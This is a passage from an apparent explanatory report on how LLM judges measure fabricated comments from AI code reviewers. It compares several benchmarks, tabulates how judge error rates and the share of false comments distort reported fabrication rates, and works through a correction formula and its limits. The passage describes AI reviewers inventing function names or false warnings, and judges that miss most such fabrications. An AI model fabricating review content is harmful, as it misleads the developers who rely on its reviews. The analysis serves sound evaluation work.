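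### Why the results differ

HalluJudge's best setup caught more than half of the hallucinated comments, while most judges in CRJudgeBench caught fewer than a fifth of the untrustworthy ones. The models differed, but differences between the tasks probably explain more of the gap.

HalluJudge rejects a claim that the diff doesn't support, while judges in CRJudgeBench are instructed not to treat missing evidence as proof of an error. A CRJudgeBench judge that briefly searches a large repository and finds nothing will therefore tend to accept the comment. Accuracy was lowest on PostHog, the largest project in the benchmark at about ten million lines of code, though Pan and colleagues did not test whether size was the reason.

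Most of the false comments in CRJudgeBench are sensible human comments with one detail changed, so the tone, subject and most of the wording still fit the code. An AI reviewer's own mistakes can be more obvious, such as a warning about SQL injection in a diff with no query. But they can also be subtle, and in Jain and colleagues' data, the judges missed most of the naturally occurring false comments too.

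Finally, the share of false comments in a test changes some scores even if the judge doesn't change at all. Take a judge that catches 80% of false comments and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones:

| Share of comments that are false | Similar to | Rejections that are right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | CRJudgeBench | 82% | 0.70 |
| 22% | HalluJudge | 69% | 0.66 |
| 7.5% | *Beyond Consensus* | 39% | 0.47 |

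When false comments are rare, a grader that wrongly rejects even a small share of the sound ones can reject more sound comments than false ones. SWE-PRBench's kappa of 0.75 comes from a sample in which the three labels were equally common, so it would probably differ if the labels appeared at their natural frequencies.

### What this does to a reported fabrication rate

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out how a judge's errors distort the shares it reports. Applied to fabrication, the relationship is:

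reported rate = (share of fabrications caught × true rate) + (share of sound comments wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

With the error rates from CRJudgeBench, two of the judges would report:

| True fabrication rate | Reported by Claude Opus 5 | Reported by Sentinel |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| 30% | 4.4% | 12.2% |
| 50% | 6.4% | 19.5% |

With Claude Opus 5 as the judge, a tool that fabricates half of its comments would look quite safe, and similar to one that fabricates a tenth. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which covers AI agents that handle customers' transactions, concludes that a near-zero rate from such a judge gives no information about the true rate.

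These error rates can't describe the judge in SWE-PRBench, however. A judge with Claude Opus 5's error rates would label at most 11.5% of comments as fabricated, even if every comment were false, whereas Kumar's judge labelled between 19.3% and 41.7%. Kumar's judge evidently rejects comments much more readily, perhaps because the rubric allows it to reject any comment that refers to code outside the context.

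The published rates may even be too high. If a judge caught 60% of fabrications and wrongly flagged 15% of sound comments, the measured fabrication rate would be 19.5% for a tool whose true rate is 10%, and 37.5% for one whose true rate is 50%. Kumar's validation doesn't show whether the judge's errors make the published rates too high or too low.

An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

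true rate = (reported rate − share wrongly flagged) ÷ (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

This correction works badly for a judge that misses most fabrications, because the denominator is then close to zero and magnifies every error. Claude Opus 5 caught 15 of 130 fabricated comments, so its real catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 18%. A reported fabrication rate of 4.4% would then correspond to a true rate between 18% and 53%.

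The correction is more useful with a better judge, but it still needs a fair amount of hand labelling. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge recognises 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Even if the judge graded an unlimited number of answers, people would have to label about 200 to narrow the 95% confidence interval to less than ten percentage points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that correcting for the judge's errors can also make a comparison between two tools worse if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose two AI reviewers each fabricate 30% of their comments. The first mostly invents function names, and the judge catches 80% of those. The second mostly misreads real code, and the judge catches 20%. Ignoring false alarms, the judge reports 24% for the first and 6% for the second. If the evaluator corrects both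 using the average catch rate of 50%, the estimates become 48% and 12%, which widens the false gap from 18 to 36 percentage points. To avoid this, the evaluator has to measure the judge's errors separately for each reviewer.
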